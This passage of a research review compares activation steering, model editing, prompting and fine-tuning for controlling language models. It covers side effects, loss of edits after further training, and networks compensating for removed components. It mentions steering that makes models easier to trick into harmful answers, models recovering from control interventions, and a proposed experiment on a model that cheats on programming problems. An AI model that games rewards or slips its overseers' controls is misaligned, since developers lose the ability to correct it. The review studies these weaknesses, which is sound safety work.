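Steering after training looks much better in these figures, but it started from lower scores. Tang and colleagues subtracted the vectors from the original models, which had never trained on the bad data and scored 34% or less before steering. They acknowledge that this prevents a matched comparison between the two methods. The fair test would be to subtract the vector from the fine-tuned models. Preventative steering might also have worked better at higher strengths. Tang and colleagues stopped at 3, while *Inoculation Adapters* tried 1 and 5 and got better results with 5.

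Preventative steering had little effect on general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength changed. Tang and colleagues didn't run MMLU on the models they steered after training, so they can't compare how much the two methods reduce general ability.

Safety changed more, and a developer who checked only the trait and MMLU would have missed these changes. Training on the hallucination data had made the models much more likely to answer harmful requests, and preventative steering against hallucination largely reversed this. In Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of harmful requests on one test fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, a much bigger drop than in hallucination itself. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe requests rose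 from 42% to 59% on one test and didn't change on another.

### AxBench and its successors

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. For each concept they generated 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. They then tried to make two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, work the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the score combined the three grades:

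score = 3 ÷ (1 ÷ concept + 1 ÷ relevance + 1 ÷ fluency)

An answer graded 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero for any grade makes the whole score zero. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge because of steering but ignores the question therefore scores zero.

The table includes two later methods. All the scores for steering come from interventions at layer 20, except that A-PSR intervenes in every layer.

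| Method | What it changes | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | The input | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA | A small set of added weights | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| LoReFT | Activations, along several learned directions | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one learned direction | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | Activations, along one averaged direction | 0.178 | 0.322 |
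| SAE feature | Activations, along one feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| HyperSteer, 2025 | Activations, by a vector that another network generates | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR, 2026 | Activations, by a different amount for each token | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that steering performed much worse than prompting and fine-tuning. But they counted LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it changes only activations and not the model's own weights. If LoReFT counts as steering, then steering beat LoRA in their original results. The larger gap is between interventions that were optimised for steering by gradient descent and those that came from averages or SAEs. Developers may be able to control a model without using gradient descent on its weights, but they get much better results when they use it to find the intervention.

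AxBench also showed that a direction that detects a concept well can still control it badly. On average, a linear probe ranked a text with the concept above one without it 94% of the time, but steering along the probe's direction scored only 0.098.

A-PSR, which Heyman and Vandeputte developed, learns to imitate what a prompt does inside the model. They found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere. Their method sets the strength for each token with a small probe:

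h′ = h + a × max(0, h·w + c) × v

If w = (0, 1) and c = −3, a token with activations (3, 4) gets a strength of 1 and a token with (3, 2) gets 0. The method learns w, c and the direction v for every layer. It outperformed prompting because it expressed the concepts more strongly, but it made the smaller model's answers noticeably less relevant.

Heyman and Vandeputte also tested how well persona vectors bring out three bad traits. They adjusted the strength of each method until its text was as coherent as prompted text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the standard persona vectors reached an average trait score of 30, compared with 96 for both prompting and A-PSR.

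Part of the original gap came from testing weak versions of the losing methods. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) relabelled SAE features by matching them to the tags that people had given Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the strength separately for each feature. The SAEs then scored close to AxBench's LoRA, though still below prompting. The preference-based training method from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) also raised LoRA's score on the smaller model from 0.641 to 0.793. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), which judged shorter answers, reported scores of 0.914 for LoRA and 0.867 for a learned shift of the activations. Neither kind of method has a secure lead.

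AxBench's concepts are also not typical of what developers want to control. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that they come from SAE features and are often very specific. Success at making a model mention a bridge is weak evidence that the same method can make it honest. Results were less encouraging when Kurzeja and a co-author tested steering for honesty on larger models, Google's Gemini 1.5. Their trained steering vectors raised the models' scores on a test of truthfulness by more than 10%, but stopped beating prompting when an updated version of the models responded better to prompts, and the project ended.

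### Side effects and unfamiliar inputs

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the two Gemma models and measured their effects on knowledge, mathematics, bias, safety and other abilities. No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a good prompt without causing more side effects overall. A-PSR raised the larger model's concept grade by 1.30 points out of 2, but lowered the model's other scores by an average of 12% of their range. Methods that learn the intervention generally offered a better trade-off than methods that use averages.

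Yang and colleagues also used English examples to find the strengths and directions, then gave the models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows how the smaller model's grades changed from its grades without any intervention.

| Method | Concept gain in English | Relevance lost in English | Relevance lost in other languages | Overall gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
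| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

The simple direction still brought out the concept in other languages, but it made the answers far less relevant. A developer who checked only for the concept would have seen no loss. LoRA and A-PSR lost the same share of their overall gain, so performance in unfamiliar languages is no reason to prefer training.

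Steering can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, report that standard difference-of-means steering shifts behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that the methods with the largest intended effects also made models much easier to trick into answering harmful requests. This is probably because disguised harmful requests produce activations similar to those of harmless ones, so a direction that makes a model more likely to answer harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer the disguised ones.

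### Whether edits survive more training

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited facts into several models and then fine-tuned the models on commonsense questions unrelated to the edits. Two of the editing methods they used, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, build on ROME. MEMIT edits thousands of facts at once, and AlphaEdit limits its changes to parts of the weight space that the model's other knowledge doesn't use. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 edits that worked before and after fine-tuning.

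| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 78% | 44% | 81% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93% | 55% | 25% |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 51% | 47% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93% | 50% | 24% |

Training on unrelated data can therefore undo an edit. The results vary too much for a developer to predict from one model what would happen in another. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because it stores them where they don't affect the model's other outputs, so later training can overwrite them without increasing the training loss.

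Fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed the effects of more edits than fine-tuning every layer, even though it left the edited weights unchanged.

*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that facts from GPT-2 XL's original training survived fine-tuning better than edited facts, which suggests that general forgetting doesn't fully explain the loss of edits. Its results also suggest that facts edited with ROME are especially likely to disappear from the model's answers when the later training uses a different question format. The model may therefore sometimes still contain these facts but no longer give them in response to the original question.

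*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) did a similar test with steering written into the weights. Strengthening a direction for brief answers in five models shortened the average answer from 108 tokens to 61. After reinforcement learning from human preferences, the edited models averaged 59 tokens, compared with 96 for models trained the same way without the edit. After supervised fine-tuning, the edited models averaged 69.

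That second average combines three models that kept the whole effect or became even briefer, one that lost most of it, and SOLAR-10.7B, which went from 72 tokens back to 128, slightly above where it started. Glass and colleagues give no figures for supervised fine-tuning without the edit, so the fine-tuning data may have lengthened some answers.

Glass and colleagues also edited the models to refuse fewer requests. Supervised fine-tuning reversed much of this effect, although only about 0.1% of the training examples showed a refusal. Reinforcement learning left the effect almost intact. They didn't vary the amount of opposing data, but the contrast with brevity suggests that later training is most likely to undo an edit when it rewards the behaviour that the edit removed.

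Across all the runs, fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the edit to the weights, even when the old behaviour came back. The updates affected the steering direction more than they affected random directions, but almost none of that movement was back towards the original weights. The models must have recovered the behaviour through other changes to the weights, like the two-weight network that learned a blocked lesson through its other weight. A developer therefore can't tell whether an edit still works by checking that it is still in the weights.

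If the recovered behaviour no longer depends on the old direction, steering along that direction again won't remove it. Glass and colleagues expect this but didn't test it. They recommend steering the model as it runs where possible, so that developers can update the direction.

### Networks that compensate without training

Other parts of a network can also make up for a removed component without further training, which researchers call self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that removing the components responsible for a behaviour can make others important that had hardly mattered before. A developer who deletes the components that an interpretability tool identified may therefore remove less of the behaviour than expected.

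Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain much of this without any backup that switches on. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal from these core neurons gradually and measured how much other parts of the network contributed:

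contribution = baseline + slope × signal

The core signal is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the researchers remove it and −1 when they reverse it. Suppose a neuron has a baseline of 1 and a slope of −3. It contributes −2 in the normal model, working against the right answer, and 1 when the core signal is removed. If losing the core signal would by itself lower the right answer's score by 5 points, the neuron's change offsets 3 of them, and the researchers measure a loss of only 2. The neuron does this without detecting any damage, because its contribution always rises as the core signal falls.

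Of the 81 directions that Ahmad and colleagues tested after the core neurons, 68 followed such a line, and 52 of those had negative slopes. They had selected directions linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ for other directions. The slopes tended to be steeper where the weights connected a direction more closely to the core. This is encouraging because developers could measure the compensation beforehand and change the counterweights too. Such compensation differs from recovery through training, which can create routes that didn't exist when the developer made the edit.

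Models can compensate for steering as well as for deletion. Heyman and Vandeputte found that steering at a single layer produced unnatural activations, which later layers partly undid. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* notes that Llama 3.3 70B can already recover from some steering, and warns developers not to rely on steering in their safety plans. Its prediction that larger models will resist steering more is a guess, but developers can test it whenever they release a model.

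### Where steering and editing are enough

Steering is already good enough for adjusting the style or subject of a finished model's text, particularly when the developer needs to vary the strength. It can also make a prompt more effective. In Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments, adding steering to a written formatting instruction raised the rate at which Mistral-7B followed the instruction from 61.8% to 85.5%, although the text became less coherent. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* reports that its method for suppressing a concept withstood attacks that defeated a prompt.

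Editing suits a small number of factual corrections in a model that nobody will train again. If training continues, the developer should test the edits after each round and keep a list of them so it can reapply them.

Neither steering nor editing replaces training well when a model needs a new skill. They are also risky as the only protection against a serious danger, because steering can fail on unfamiliar inputs and an edit can stop working after an unrelated update. For reward hacking, steering could be a useful stopgap while developers fix the training exercises and retrain the model.

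### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares gradient-free control with fine-tuning and then tests both under further training. AxBench and the study by Yang and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning on the same models and examples, but didn't continue training afterwards. Glass and colleagues continued training, but didn't compare their edits with fine-tuning for the same behaviour. Wu and Tang tested suppression only during a training run.

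A better experiment would start with a model that has learned to cheat on programming problems. One team would steer or edit the model, another would train it further, using the same detector to lower the reward for cheating, and a third would only write instructions for it. Each team would have the same labelled examples, computing budget and working hours. The organisers would measure cheating, honest solutions and side effects, including on a kind of loophole none of the teams had seen.

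The teams would then put all the models through the same ordinary fine-tuning and repeat the tests. The steering team would run them twice, first with its old direction and then with a new one computed from the updated model. If the new direction worked as well as the original had, the old one wouldn't need to keep working after training, because developers could easily compute a replacement. If even the new direction failed while the retrained model stayed honest, developers who keep updating their models would need a control method that works through gradient descent.
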